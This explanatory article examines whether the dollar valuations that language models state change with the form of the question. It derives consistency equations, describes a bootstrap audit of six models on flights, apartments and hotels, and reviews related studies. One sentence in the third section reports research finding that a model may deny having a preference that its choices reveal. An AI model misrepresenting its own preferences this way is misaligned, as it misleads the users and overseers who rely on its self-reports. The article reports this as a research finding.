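# How the form of a question changes the willingness to pay that a language model states

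## Three ways to ask a model what an option is worth

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the highest price a person would pay for an item. Economists usually estimate it by surveying people or by studying what they buy. Software that shops, books or ranks options for someone now often asks a large language model to estimate it instead. The software sends the model one or more options and a preference description, which is a short text about what the user cares about. The model replies with a dollar amount.

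Programs use dollar amounts because they can do arithmetic with them, but people mostly can't supply such figures themselves. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) considers users who can say in plain words what matters to them but have no precise formula that would let a computer pick the best option from a long list. One of its test cases contains 4,938 candidate timetables for university exams, too many for a person to read through. Auctions require figures more directly, since a bid is a number. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) describes a bidding assistant in which a language model infers a value for each bundle of goods from the assistant's exchanges with the bidder. The assistant then applies a discount factor of 0.75 to avoid overstating what the bundle is worth to the bidder.

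Some systems also make the purchase. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they would sell, what they might buy and what they would pay, then traded on their behalf with a budget of $100 each. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval.

In such a setup, nobody checks a valuation before the software acts on it, so it matters whether the valuation depends on the form of the question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models different forms of question about the same flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and found that the answers often disagree by more than chance would explain. Whether answers count as disagreeing depends on what each question asks for and which equations should connect the answers.

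### Whose value the figure stands for

When a model replies "$390", the figure may represent what the option is worth to this particular user. Jovine and colleagues aim to estimate this value. They treat the preference description as one person's account of their own wishes and judge their system by how well its pick matches that person's ranking. To check such a figure, a researcher would ask the user.

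A stated WTP may instead represent what a consumer of some type would pay. Market researchers want this, and for them the right result is the distribution of answers that a panel of real people would give. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) uses 57 surveys of personal care products, with 9,300 human responses, and reports that models asked directly for numerical ratings produce unrealistic distributions. WTP estimates derived from model responses have similar problems. According to *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), Brand and colleagues found that these estimates are sometimes close to those from human studies but often inaccurate, and that some have the wrong sign, so that a feature people would pay for appears as one they would pay to avoid.

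The figure may instead reflect the model's own default trade-off, the one it makes when the instructions don't specify one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models menus of investments without saying how much risk the client would tolerate. All the models were risk averse, though to different degrees. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose hotel rooms for a user and calculated the WTP those choices imply. They state that they are not simulating people, and they use human figures only for comparison. *Utility Engineering* (2025) computes "exchange rates" from models' choices, such as how many lives in one country a model trades for lives in another, and notes that the same model may deny having any such preference when asked directly.

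It is debatable how stable a leaning like this is in a model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' rankings of countries change with the deployment context. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) uses "prior" to mean the choice rule a shopping agent follows when the user has stated no preference. Telling the agent to prioritise price made it more sensitive to price, but it still favoured products in certain positions on the page.

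An ordinary shopping query mixes the three together. In one of Ford and colleagues' flight descriptions, the user is willing to pay "somewhat more" for a shorter trip. The user hasn't said how much more, but the model has to return a number. Part of that number must come from elsewhere, perhaps from what travellers typically pay or from the model's own leaning, and the reply doesn't show how much came from each source.

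Ford and colleagues don't try to separate them either. They collected no human data and test only whether a model's figures are consistent with one another. Consistent figures can still be wrong. A model that overstated every WTP by $50 could pass all of their checks, because the $50 would cancel out in every comparison between two items.

### From willingness to pay to utility

In economics, utility is a number assigned to each outcome so that the outcomes a person prefers get larger numbers. If we know only how outcomes compare, someone has to choose where zero goes, because adding 100 to every number changes no comparison. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* sets zero at "no change" to compare values across contexts. For purchases, the obvious zero is buying nothing, which Ford and colleagues use. They add that the zero is part of their measurement model and does not appear in the prompt.

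An item, in their usage, is a thing described in words, such as a five-hour flight with a given airline. An offer is an item together with its listed price. Write x for an item and p for its price; the offer is then the pair (x, p). The assumption that connects the two is quasi-linear utility:

U(x, p) = U(x) − p

Here U(x) is the item's value in dollars, and the offer is worth U(x) minus the price. Auction theory uses the same rule. Roughgarden (2014), in *Lectures Notes on Algorithmic Game Theory*, defines each bidder's valuation v as the most the bidder would pay. A bidder who loses gets utility 0, and one who wins at price p gets v − p.

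The formula holds only if each dollar spent reduces utility by the same amount, whether it is the first or the four-hundredth. It also requires that the price not affect how good the item is, because U(x) does not contain p.

In this rule, Ford and colleagues let every item have its own free value, whatever its features. They don't assume that each hour of flying time lowers a flight's value by a fixed sum, or that an apartment's value rises in proportion to its floor area. So if no set of values fits the answers, the reason can't be a crude theory of what people like about flights.

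### What each question asks for

The item query names one item without a price. It gives the model the preference description and asks for the maximum the user would pay. Call the answer v. By definition, v is the price at which taking the item and going without it are equally good; a set of lecture slides, UBC's *Quasilinear Mechanisms; Groves Mechanism*, describes the bidder at this point as indifferent between keeping the money and getting the item. Buying at price v gives utility U(x) − v, and buying nothing gives 0. Setting the two equal gives

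U(x) − v = 0, so v = U(x).

The item query therefore aims at the item's dollar value, measured from the baseline of not buying.

The offer-pair query names two offers, a = (x, p) and b = (y, q). In the stylised wording of Ford and colleagues, offer A is item x at price p and offer B is item y at price q, and the model must say what signed amount to add to B's price so that the user becomes indifferent between them. A positive answer means that B could cost more and still match A. A negative answer means that B has to get cheaper. Call the answer r. After the adjustment B costs q + r, and indifference requires

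U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p.

Moving r to one side gives

r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

The right-hand side is the utility of offer b minus the utility of offer a. The sign of a single answer therefore indicates which offer the user should prefer, and its size indicates by how many dollars. Adding back the price gap gives the difference in utility between the items themselves: U(y) − U(x) = r + (q − p).

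A path sum gets at the same difference by a detour. Put a third offer, m = (z, s), between a and b. One offer-pair query compares a with m, another compares m with b, and the program adds the answers. If the model's answers follow the formula, the total is

([U(z) − s] − [U(x) − p]) + ([U(y) − q] − [U(z) − s]).

The term U(z) − s appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels and leaves [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p], the target of the direct question. A longer path telescopes: every intermediate offer cancels in the same way, whether or not the user would ever want it. In theory, the path can be any length.

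All these routes end in a dollar figure. (A program can also have the model simply pick an option and derive dollar values afterwards from many such picks.) Two equalities then follow, and most of the evidence on question form is a matter of checking them:

- Direct against path: the answer to the offer-pair query from a to b equals the path sum from a to b.
- Pair against items: the answer to the offer-pair query from a to b equals [v(y) − q] − [v(x) − p], where v(x) and v(y) are the answers to the two item queries.

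Both hold only for averages. A model can give different numbers when it gets the same prompt again, so Ford and colleagues asked each model every question 15 times and compared the mean answers. On each call, the model saw the preference description and the items or offers at hand but none of its earlier answers, so it could not adjust a new figure to fit an old one. The researchers define a model as self-consistent if a single dollar value for each item reproduces its average answers to all the queries.

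Both equalities should hold on average even if every call simulates a different traveller. They involve only addition and subtraction, so if each traveller obeys the quasi-linear rule, the average over travellers does too. The means can then violate the equalities only if the two questions lead the model to simulate different groups of travellers, in which case the form of the question has changed whose value the model reports.

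### An invented example

The numbers below are made up. Let x be a slower flight listed at $220 and y a faster one listed at $300. A program asks a model about both flights in each of the three ways and averages the answers over repeated calls.

When asked about the flights one at a time, the model puts the user's WTP at $300 for x, the slower flight, and $390 for y, the faster one. Flight x would leave the user $80 better off and y would leave them $90 better off, so y comes out ahead by $10 in the item queries.

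The model outputs −$15 when asked for a comparison. The price of the faster flight would have to drop to $285 for the user to be indifferent between the two offers, so the user should take x.

The program also tries a path through an offer with a flight of medium length. The step from x to this middle offer gives +$20, and the step from the middle offer to y gives −$25. The path sum is −$5, which again favours x, but by a smaller amount.

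| Form of question | Calculation | Value of offer y minus value of offer x | Offer favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two item queries | ($390 − $300) − ($300 − $220) | +$10 | y |
| One offer-pair query | answer taken as it stands | −$15 | x |
| Path sum | $20 − $25 | −$5 | x |

A residual is the difference between two estimates of the same utility difference. Subtracting the item-query estimate from the direct answer gives a residual of −15 − 10 = −$25, and subtracting the path estimate gives −15 − (−5) = −$10. To compare residuals for flights with those for apartments, Ford and colleagues divide the absolute value of each residual by the mean listed price of the two offers, here $260, ignoring the prices of the intermediate offers. The two residuals are 9.6% and 3.8% of that mean.

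With prices taken out, the item queries imply that the faster flight is worth $90 more, while the offer-pair query implies −15 + 80 = $65 more. Either figure might be a fair reading of a user who would pay "somewhat more".

The $25 gap is small beside a fare of $260, but it changes the booking because the item queries favoured y by only $10. A program that uses item queries books the faster flight, while one that uses the offer-pair query books the slower one. If the two offers lay $200 apart, the same gap would not change the booking. Averages can also fall on opposite sides of zero by chance, so Ford and colleagues count a reversal as supported only where both estimates have 95% intervals that exclude zero.

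### When unequal answers would be reasonable

The equalities follow from quasi-linear utility, which many sensible people don't have. Ford and colleagues list three cases that their dollar model leaves out: binding budgets, wealth effects and items that no finite sum would compensate for. A fourth case is a shopper who treats the price as information about quality.

The first difference comes from the budget. In the invented flight example, if the faster flight is worth $390 to a user who has only $350 to spend, a well-informed model should answer that the user would pay at most $350. The item queries then give (350 − 300) − (300 − 220) = −$30, in favour of x. The budget doesn't affect the offer-pair query, because the user can afford the faster flight at $310, the price at which it leaves them as well off as the slower one at $220. The correct answer to that query is therefore +$10, in favour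 of y. Although every answer is correct, the two forms differ by $40 and favour opposite flights.

Roughgarden includes the ceiling in the formula by setting utility to v − p when p is within the budget and to minus infinity when p exceeds it. *Bayesian Mechanism Design for Budget-Constrained Agents* (2011) uses the same utility function and cites spectrum auctions and search advertising as settings where budgets bind. Roughgarden also remarks that the extra term is hardly needed in a single-item auction, since a bidder's WTP is presumably already below the budget. That is fine for one item on its own, but the problem in the flight example comes from subtracting a WTP that the budget has capped from one that it hasn't.

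This concern applies to the audit because one of the apartment descriptions has the user "still staying within a reasonable rental budget" but gives no amount. A model that takes the phrase into account has to guess a ceiling, which could lower its answers for the most attractive apartments.

A wealth effect is a milder version of the same thing. Each dollar matters more to a person who has fewer left. Imagine a tenant (again invented) with $2,500 a month, whose utility is the apartment's own worth plus the square root of the dollars that remain. Apartment x is worth 10 units to this tenant, and apartment y is worth 20. The tenant would pay at most $900 for x, which lowers the square root from 50 to 40, and at most $1,600 for y, which lowers it from 50 to 30. Now let x rent for $475 and y for $1,175. Each rent is $425 below the tenant's maximum, so the item queries give a tie. But the tenant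 prefers y at these rents and would keep preferring it until its rent reached $1,275, so the truthful answer to the offer-pair query is +$100.

This is because the item query finds the rent at which the tenant would walk away, where money is tight and each dollar matters a lot, while the offer-pair query works at rents closer to those offered. The size of the effect depends on the share of income at stake. Ford and colleagues used three fares from $220 to $520 as starting points for their flight comparisons, and at that scale the effect is probably slight for most travellers. It may not be slight for the starting rents in their apartment comparisons, which ran from $1,400 to $3,400 a month.

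Price as a sign of quality is a different case, because the user's preferences are still exactly quasi-linear in money but the item being valued changes. An item query shows no price, whereas an offer-pair query shows two, and a reader may take a high price as a hint that the room has something the description left out. The hotel offers in the audit make this inference easy to draw, because they combine three star ratings with three nightly prices in every possible way. One of the nine is a half-star room at $1,000 a night, which would puzzle a real customer.

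In the hotel task run by Reusens and colleagues, several smaller models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, showed a positive weight on price, as if more expensive rooms were better. But these models also tended to pick whichever option came first, and the fitted choice model explained very little of their choices, so the positive weight may only reflect noisy answers. Reusens and colleagues called such estimates illogical and left those models out of their main results. Models may still read a higher price as a sign of quality, but nobody has tested this here.

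Some trade-offs have no price. A traveller who must be at a wedding on Saturday morning has no use for a flight that lands on Saturday night, however large the discount. The offer-pair query then has no correct answer, but the prompt still asks for one number, and in the main audit the six models returned a usable figure on all but one of 27,000 calls. The item query has a related limit. If someone would rather stay home than take an item, its utility to them is below zero, but the answer for "the most the user would pay" will usually be $0. Neither problem should affect the published results much, since the preference descriptions include priorities and willingness to compromise but no absolute requirements.

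The path equality holds in more of these cases than the item equality does. It requires each offer to have a single dollar utility, however that utility splits into item and price. If a price of $1,000 a night makes a room seem better, the offer still has a single value, and the steps of a path still cancel, provided the user's impression of the room stays fixed while the question moves the price up and down. The steps also cancel under a budget, as long as every adjusted price stays below the limit. Wealth effects prevent the cancellation, because a dollar is worth different amounts at different steps.

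A shopping program can still choose wrongly in these exceptional cases. Subtracting each option's price from its WTP and picking the largest remainder relies on the assumption that utility is quasi-linear. For the traveller with $350, this method would choose the wrong flight even though both WTP answers are correct.

### Consistent signs, inconsistent dollars

A weaker requirement is that the model's answers rank the offers consistently. If they rank b above a and c above b, they should also rank c above a. Economists call this transitivity, and a model can satisfy it perfectly even when its dollar amounts are inconsistent with one another.

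Suppose a model rates offer b $20 better than offer a, offer c $30 better than b, and c $10 better than a. The answers agree on the order, with c best and a worst. But the first two imply that c is $50 better than a, while the direct comparison gives $10, so no assignment of one value per offer can reproduce all three answers.

Ford and colleagues give the exact condition under which one utility per offer fits the average answers. If each offer is a point and each answer is an arrow between two points, the condition is that the answers around every closed loop sum to zero, with the sign flipped for any arrow that the loop follows backwards. In the example, the loop from a to b to c and back to a gives 20 + 30 − 10 = $40, so the answers fail this test. If the dollar amounts pass, the order is also consistent, but a consistent order doesn't guarantee that the amounts pass.

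The order may be enough for a program that wants a ranking at today's prices, but not once a price changes. If offer c goes up by $25, it becomes worse than a by $15 according to the direct answer, but is still better by $25 according to the path. The two methods gave the same order before the increase only because the prices happened to put c ahead under both, despite the $40 difference between their results.

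There is some evidence that a model's ranking of options can stay fairly stable while the strength of its preferences changes. Buchanan and Foster found near-perfect transitivity in their investment menus, yet adding a third asset that was plainly worse than one already on the menu could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. Their models made forced choices about risk and named no dollar values, so the result applies to willingness to pay only by analogy. They also observe that the instability becomes visible only when a model is nearly indifferent, because a small shift can then flip its choice. A program that records only which option was chosen would miss the instability most of the time, whereas one that works with dollar amounts uses the strength of preference in every calculation.

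## Testing whether the answers fit one set of values

A loop of answers may fail to sum to zero just because of chance variation between calls. Ford and colleagues therefore pool all the questions about one set of options. They find the dollar values, one per item, that best reproduce the average answers, then check whether chance could explain the remaining error.

### The questions and the models

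The audit describes its items in little detail. A flight has a travel time and an airline. An apartment has a floor area, a commute, a number of bedrooms and a building type, and a hotel room has only a star rating. Each flight comparison starts from a five-hour Delta flight at $220, a 6.5-hour United flight at $360 or an eight-hour American flight at $520.

Each domain has three preference descriptions. For flights, one traveller wants the lowest fare, another wants a short trip, and the third wants a balance of the two. The apartment and hotel descriptions also differ in how much price matters. A hurried traveller and a thrifty one should value the same flight differently, so Ford and colleagues analyse each combination of domain and description separately, which gives nine groups of questions per model.

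Within each group, the researchers picked pairs of offers to compare, with six pairs for flights, six for apartments and four for hotels. Each pair leads to five offer-pair queries. One compares the two offers directly, and the other four form two indirect comparisons, each through a single intermediate offer. The groups also include item queries about all the hotel rooms and some of the flights and apartments.

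| Per preference description | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 19 | 21 | 3 |
| Offers | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| Offer-pair queries | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Item queries | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| All queries | 38 | 39 | 23 |

Over three descriptions this comes to 300 queries. Ford and colleagues sent each query to each model in 15 separate calls, or 4,500 calls per model, on 27 and 28 July 2026. They used three proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5) along with GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They have no permanent version numbers for the models, so the date is the only record of which version answered. Some of the differences between models may come from their settings. Qwen, for example, ran with its reasoning mode off, while most of the others ran on their providers' default settings.

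Each type of query had one fixed wording. Ford and colleagues chose the offer-pair wording after piloting five variants. They say they chose it because models interpreted the plus and minus signs correctly and returned readable, plausible numbers, and that they didn't look at how consistent the answers were. Choosing the wording by its consistency would have biased the result. They also fixed the prompts, the number of calls and the significance threshold before analysing the full runs, though they did not register the plan publicly.

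### From 15 answers to one error figure

The calculation starts by averaging the 15 answers to each query and adding the price gap back to the averages for offer pairs. Each average then estimates either one item's value or the difference between two items' values.

A least-squares fit then finds the value for each item that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the average answers and the answers those values imply, with every query weighted equally. The root mean squared error, T, is the square root of the average squared gap. It is roughly how far, in dollars, an average answer typically falls from the answer that the best-fitting values imply.

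For the two invented flights from earlier, the item queries gave $300 for the slower flight and $390 for the faster one, while the offer-pair query implied a difference of only $65. No two values fit all three figures. The best fit is $308.33 and $381.67, a difference of $73.33, which is off by $8.33 on each figure. So T is $8.33, even though the two forms of question disagree by $25. Because the fit spreads a disagreement over all the answers involved, T is smaller than the gap that would appear if a program switched from one form to the other.

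To judge whether a given T is too large for chance, Ford and colleagues simulate a model that is consistent but just as noisy as the real one. They use a bootstrap, which means reusing the observed scatter in place of an assumed bell curve:

1. For each query, subtract the average from the 15 answers. This leaves 15 deviations that record how much the model's answers scatter on that query.
2. Draw 15 deviations at random, with repeats allowed, and add them to the answer that the fitted values imply.
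3. Do this for every query, fit a fresh set of values to the artificial averages, and compute a new T.
4. Repeat 2,000 times. The p-value is, give or take a tiny correction, the share of simulated Ts at least as large as the real one.

The refitting in step 3 is necessary because the real T comes from values fitted to noisy averages, and such a fit absorbs some of the noise. If the simulated Ts were not computed the same way, the comparison would be too lenient on the model.

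If the nine groups were independent and each test used the usual 5% threshold, a perfectly consistent model would fail at least one test about 37% of the time. Ford and colleagues divide the threshold by nine and reject consistency in a group only if p is at or below 0.0056. This keeps the chance of any false alarm for a given model to at most 5%, whether or not the groups are independent.

### How much error noise produces by itself

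Even a perfectly consistent model would have a T above zero, because 15 calls don't pin down an average exactly. Suppose the answers to every query have the same standard deviation, σ. Then, for a consistent model, the expected value of T² is

E[T²] = (Q − r)/Q × σ²/n

where Q is the number of queries, r is the number of values that the fit can adjust independently, and n is the number of calls per query. The term σ²/n is the variance of an average of n answers. The fraction in front of it is the share of the noise that the fit can't absorb. With 19 adjustable values and 38 averages, a flight group's fit absorbs half.

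Suppose σ is $60. The variance of each average is then 3,600/15 = 240, and the square root of half that is about 11. A consistent model whose answers have a standard deviation of $60 would then show an error of about $11 on flights. The six real models' average errors on flights ranged from $7.70 to $18.40, so an error of that size means little unless we know how much the answers vary.

If the answers are really inconsistent, expected T² is the noise term plus the average of δ² over all the queries, where δ is the gap between a query's long-run average answer and the answer implied by the best-fitting values. More calls shrink only the noise. With 60 calls per query instead of 15, the $11 in the example would drop to about $5.50, but the contribution from δ would not change.

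### Results for the six models

The table gives each model's T, averaged over the three descriptions in a domain, in dollars and as a percentage of the mean listed price of the offers compared. The last column shows the number of groups in which the test rejected consistency.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Groups rejected, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $16.90 (4.6%) | $38.30 (1.6%) | $109.20 (19.9%) | 9 |
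| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $7.70 (2.1%) | $47.50 (2.0%) | $104.00 (18.9%) | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | $14.60 (4.0%) | $51.70 (2.2%) | $105.70 (19.2%) | 9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $10.90 (3.0%) | $73.90 (3.2%) | $127.60 (23.2%) | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18.10 (4.9%) | $142.30 (6.1%) | $198.00 (36.0%) | 9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18.40 (5.0%) | $65.30 (2.8%) | $247.20 (44.9%) | 4 |

For five of the models, no set of values fits the answers in any of the nine groups, and for Qwen, none fits in four of the groups. Of these 49 rejections, 47 have p-values below 0.001.

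The test can reject a model's answers over a very small error. Gemini's answers about flights for the price-focused traveller miss the best-fitting values by $4.40, or 1.2% of the fare, and the test rejects them (p < 0.001). Qwen's answers to the same questions miss by $21.10 but are not rejected at the corrected threshold (p = 0.010). Gemini's answers must have varied so little that the test could detect an error of a few dollars. Ford and colleagues point out that, with enough calls, a test of exact equality will detect disagreements too small to matter, so they report the size of the error next to the p-value.

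Qwen has the fewest rejections but also the largest hotel error of any model. All three of its hotel groups fail, as does the flight group with the balanced traveller. Its apartment groups all pass, with p-values of 0.025, 0.171 and 0.379, even though their errors ($53 to $75) are larger than those of Claude's apartment groups ($28 to $52), which all fail.

By the noise formula, Qwen's answers would need a standard deviation of about $380 for noise alone to produce its $67 error on apartments for the rent-focused tenant. That is large for rents that start between $1,400 and $3,400, but it is probably close to the actual figure, because more than a third of the simulations built from Qwen's own scatter gave errors of at least $67. Qwen may be consistent about apartments but very noisy, or it may be inconsistent in a way that 15 calls can't reveal. Either would be a problem for a program that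 makes one call and uses the number it gets.

The size of the error also varies with the preference description. For flights, the description that prioritizes a short trip gives the largest error in four of the six models. For apartments, the one that prioritizes space does so in five. For hotels, the one that prioritizes price gives the smallest error in five. Perhaps when a user cares mainly about price, a model has less to value in dollars, so its answers differ by fewer dollars. This is a guess based on only three descriptions per domain, and Ford and colleagues don't test it.

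### Why the hotel figures look so bad

The three sets of questions aren't equally hard to fit, so Ford and colleagues warn against reading the table as evidence that models are far worse at valuing hotel rooms than flights.

The hotel fit uses three values to match 23 averages, and the flight fit uses 19 values to match 38. With the same $60 scatter as before, noise alone would produce an error of about $14 for hotels and $11 for flights. Extra values can also absorb real inconsistency, so the same inconsistency in a model's answers may produce a smaller error for flights.

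The hotel set also differs in its prices. Each of the three rooms appears at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, while every apartment and nearly every flight has a single listed price. If a model takes a high price as a sign of quality, adjusting an apartment's fitted value can hide some of the resulting error, but this doesn't work for a room, whose one value has to fit all three prices. The hotel questions are therefore a much tougher test of the quasi-linear assumption that a model treats each extra dollar of price as lowering the offer's worth by a dollar, and some of the hotel error may come from models violating that assumption.

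Comparisons between domains also depend on whether the error is measured in dollars or as a percentage of the price, because the mean listed price is about $370 for flights, $550 for hotels and well over $2,000 for apartments. Claude's error on apartments is more than twice its error on flights in dollars, but only about a third as large as a percentage of the price. The hotel error is still substantial, since it exceeds $100 for every model and the cheapest offers in the set cost $100, but it doesn't support a ranking of domains.

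### Limits of the audit

T covers all the queries in a group at once, so it doesn't show whether the item queries conflict with the offer-pair queries or the offer-pair queries conflict with each other. Ford and colleagues check both separately. T also doesn't show which answers are closer to what the user wants.

A more serious limit is that the audit used only one wording for each type of query. Another wording of the item query might move its answers closer to the offer-pair answers or further from them. The audit therefore shows only that the answers to these particular prompts are inconsistent. The form of the question is the most likely explanation because it is the largest difference between the prompts.

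The researchers wrote the items and preference descriptions by hand and chose which pairs to compare, so the results don't estimate how often a real shopper would run into an inconsistency. The models in the audit also had no access to their previous valuations. A shopping assistant with that access might make later valuations agree with earlier ones, which would remove the inconsistency without making the figures more accurate.

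Human data are also lacking. People are inconsistent about willingness to pay too, and a designer who is replacing human judgments with a model's needs to know which are less consistent. Ford and colleagues suggest asking people the same questions, which would also show which form of question brings the model's answers closer to the values people state.

### Newer models and related tests

No replication of the audit seems to have appeared by early October 2026. In the closest later test in dollars, *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published survey about water quality in American river basins. The model advises a household with a stated income and votes yes or no on a clean-up policy that would cost a certain amount in tax each year for five years. The researchers vary the tax from $20 to $3,000 and treat the amount at which yes votes fall below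 half as the household's WTP.

They then check predictions from economic theory, such as that support should fall as the tax rises and that WTP should not fall when a policy covers more. In five of eight comparisons, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a lower WTP for cleaning up the whole region than for cleaning up the local watershed inside it. The two newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which Ford and colleagues did not test, passed every test that the researchers could score.

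These results are encouraging, but the tests are much easier to pass than the audit. They require only that one value be at least as large as another, whereas the audit requires dollar amounts to add up. A model could overstate the value of the larger clean-up by $1,000 and still pass. Alexander and Kling also stress that passing doesn't make the figures right. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's estimates average about four times the human ones and Terra's about six times. The researchers compared answers to two forms of question, the vote and an open request for a maximum. They found large disagreements, but only four older models answered both. It is still unknown whether the newest models would give similar dollar values if the form of the question changed.

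*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether a model's direct estimate of a probability matches one calculated from its other estimates. It covered seven models, including the still newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For example, a model might read a news source's track record and estimate the probability that a claim is true. In separate calls, it estimates how likely the source is to be careful, how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful, and how likely it is to be true if the source is careless. If those answers are 70%, 90% and 50%, the direct answer should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%.

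GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within two percentage points on average, and the other five models did worse. Unlike Ford and colleagues, Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings and used the variation between them to separate noise from inconsistency that persists across wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds (about 6 or 7 percentage points for probabilities near 50%). Most of GLM's gap was noise, and the persistent part, 0.11, could be zero. Gemini's persistent part was 0.28, with an interval that excluded zero. Averaging over repeated calls would therefore reduce GLM's gap but do little for Gemini's. Qwen's apartment answers could reflect either noise or persistent inconsistency.

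The probability results do not show that the newest models would now pass the dollar audit. Every probability question had a correct answer, so a model could be consistent by getting each part right. In the artificial problems, every model's gap was close to zero when the prompt stated all the numbers. The largest gaps, up to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5, came from questions that combined vague wording such as "usually" with several linked claims. A user's willingness to pay "somewhat more" for a shorter flight is similarly vague.

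Work on choices also finds inconsistency that noise can't explain. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. Two of the models, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B, are related to models in the dollar audit. If a model chooses from a single ranking with independent noise, and picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of this and, like Ford and colleagues, used a bootstrap to estimate how large a shortfall noise could produce. The observed shortfall was larger in nearly all cases, and it remained significant when they held the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

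Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's calls draw on several rankings, each consistent. If a third of the calls follow the order A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A, and a third follow C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, even though every call is coherent. However, this can't fully explain the dollar results, because averages over the same mix of consistent travellers still add up.

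More capable models seem to choose more consistently. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models book hotels in New York and found that the more capable ones responded more consistently to price and quality. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models picked which tasks to carry out, and the choices of the more capable ones contained fewer cycles. But steadier answers make an inconsistency easier to detect. In the dollar audit, the three proprietary models have the smallest hotel errors, at 19% to 20% of the price, and the test still rejects all of their groups.

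## Valuing items one at a time or comparing two offers

To test whether item queries and offer-pair queries disagree, Ford and colleagues compute a residual for each pair of offers. The residual is the average offer-pair answer minus the difference implied by the two item queries. The 16 pairs, each under three preference descriptions, give 48 comparisons per model and 288 in all.

### Telling a disagreement from noise

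The residual combines three averages, one from the offer-pair query and two from the item queries, and all three are noisy. If the 15 answers behind them have standard deviations s₁, s₂ and s₃, the standard error of the residual is

SE = √[(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²)/15]

and its 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The listed prices are known exactly, so they add no noise.

In the invented flight example, the residual was −$25. If each set of answers has a standard deviation of $20, the standard error is about $9 and the interval is about −$43 to −$7, so noise is an unlikely explanation. If the standard deviation is $60, the interval is −$78 to +$28, and the same residual could easily be due to chance.

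For a self-consistent model, the interval would exclude zero in about 5% of comparisons, or two or three of the 48. That rate may be closer to 7%, because this approximation is less accurate with only 15 answers. All six models have much higher rates, from 41.7% for Qwen 3.6 27B to 87.5% for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Model | Interval excludes zero, of 48 | Supported reversals | Different amount, no supported reversal | Noise could explain the difference |
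|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 (85.4%) | 6 | 35 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 (77.1%) | 4 | 33 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 (83.3%) | 1 | 39 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 (64.6%) | 2 | 29 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 (87.5%) | 5 | 37 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 (41.7%) | 1 | 19 | 28 |
| All models | 211 (73.3%) | 19 | 192 | 77 |

The last three columns separate outcomes by how they affect a shopping program. In a supported reversal, the program buys a different offer depending on which form of question it uses. Where only the amount differs, a program that picks one of the two offers usually makes the same choice with either form, but a program that bids the amount would bid differently. Where noise could explain the difference, the two forms may agree or differ by too little for 15 calls to show. Qwen has by far the most comparisons of this kind, which fits the large scatter in its answers.

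Every supported reversal also counts as a residual that excludes zero. Its two estimates lie on opposite sides of zero, each by more than its own margin of error, so the distance between them must be larger than the residual's margin of error.

The criterion for a supported reversal is strict. In the invented flight example, with a standard deviation of $20, the item queries favour the faster flight by $10, but the interval for that estimate runs from about −$4 to +$24, so the reversal would not count as supported. A program that acted on the averages would still book a different flight under each form. The averages therefore probably favour different offers in more cases than the 19 counted as reversals.

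Some of the 19 supported reversals could be due to chance. A self-consistent model produces one at most about once in 800 comparisons if the two estimates are equally noisy, but the rate can rise to about one in 40 if one estimate is precise and the other very noisy. The single reversals for GPT-5.5 and Qwen might therefore be due to chance, while the six for Claude and five for Llama are harder to explain that way. However, different pairs of offers can share an item query, so the 48 comparisons are not independent, and one odd valuation may produce several disagreements.

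### Why the largest errors rarely change the choice

Hotels have the largest errors in dollars and as a share of price, but almost no reversals. The table below adds up the six models' results within each domain. Its third column counts a residual as large only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its size is at least a quarter of the two offers' mean price.

| Domain | Interval excludes zero | Large residual | Supported reversal |
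|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (108 comparisons) | 82 (76%) | 6 (6%) | 12 (11%) |
| Apartments (108 comparisons) | 68 (63%) | 3 (3%) | 6 (6%) |
| Hotels (72 comparisons) | 61 (85%) | 37 (51%) | 1 (1%) |

This happens because a choice depends on the gap between the offers as well as on the size of the residual. Let g be the utility difference according to the item queries and R the residual, so that the offer-pair answer is g + R. The choice flips only if R has the opposite sign to g and a larger absolute value. If R has the same sign as g, the offer-pair query gives the same choice by a wider margin, however large R is.

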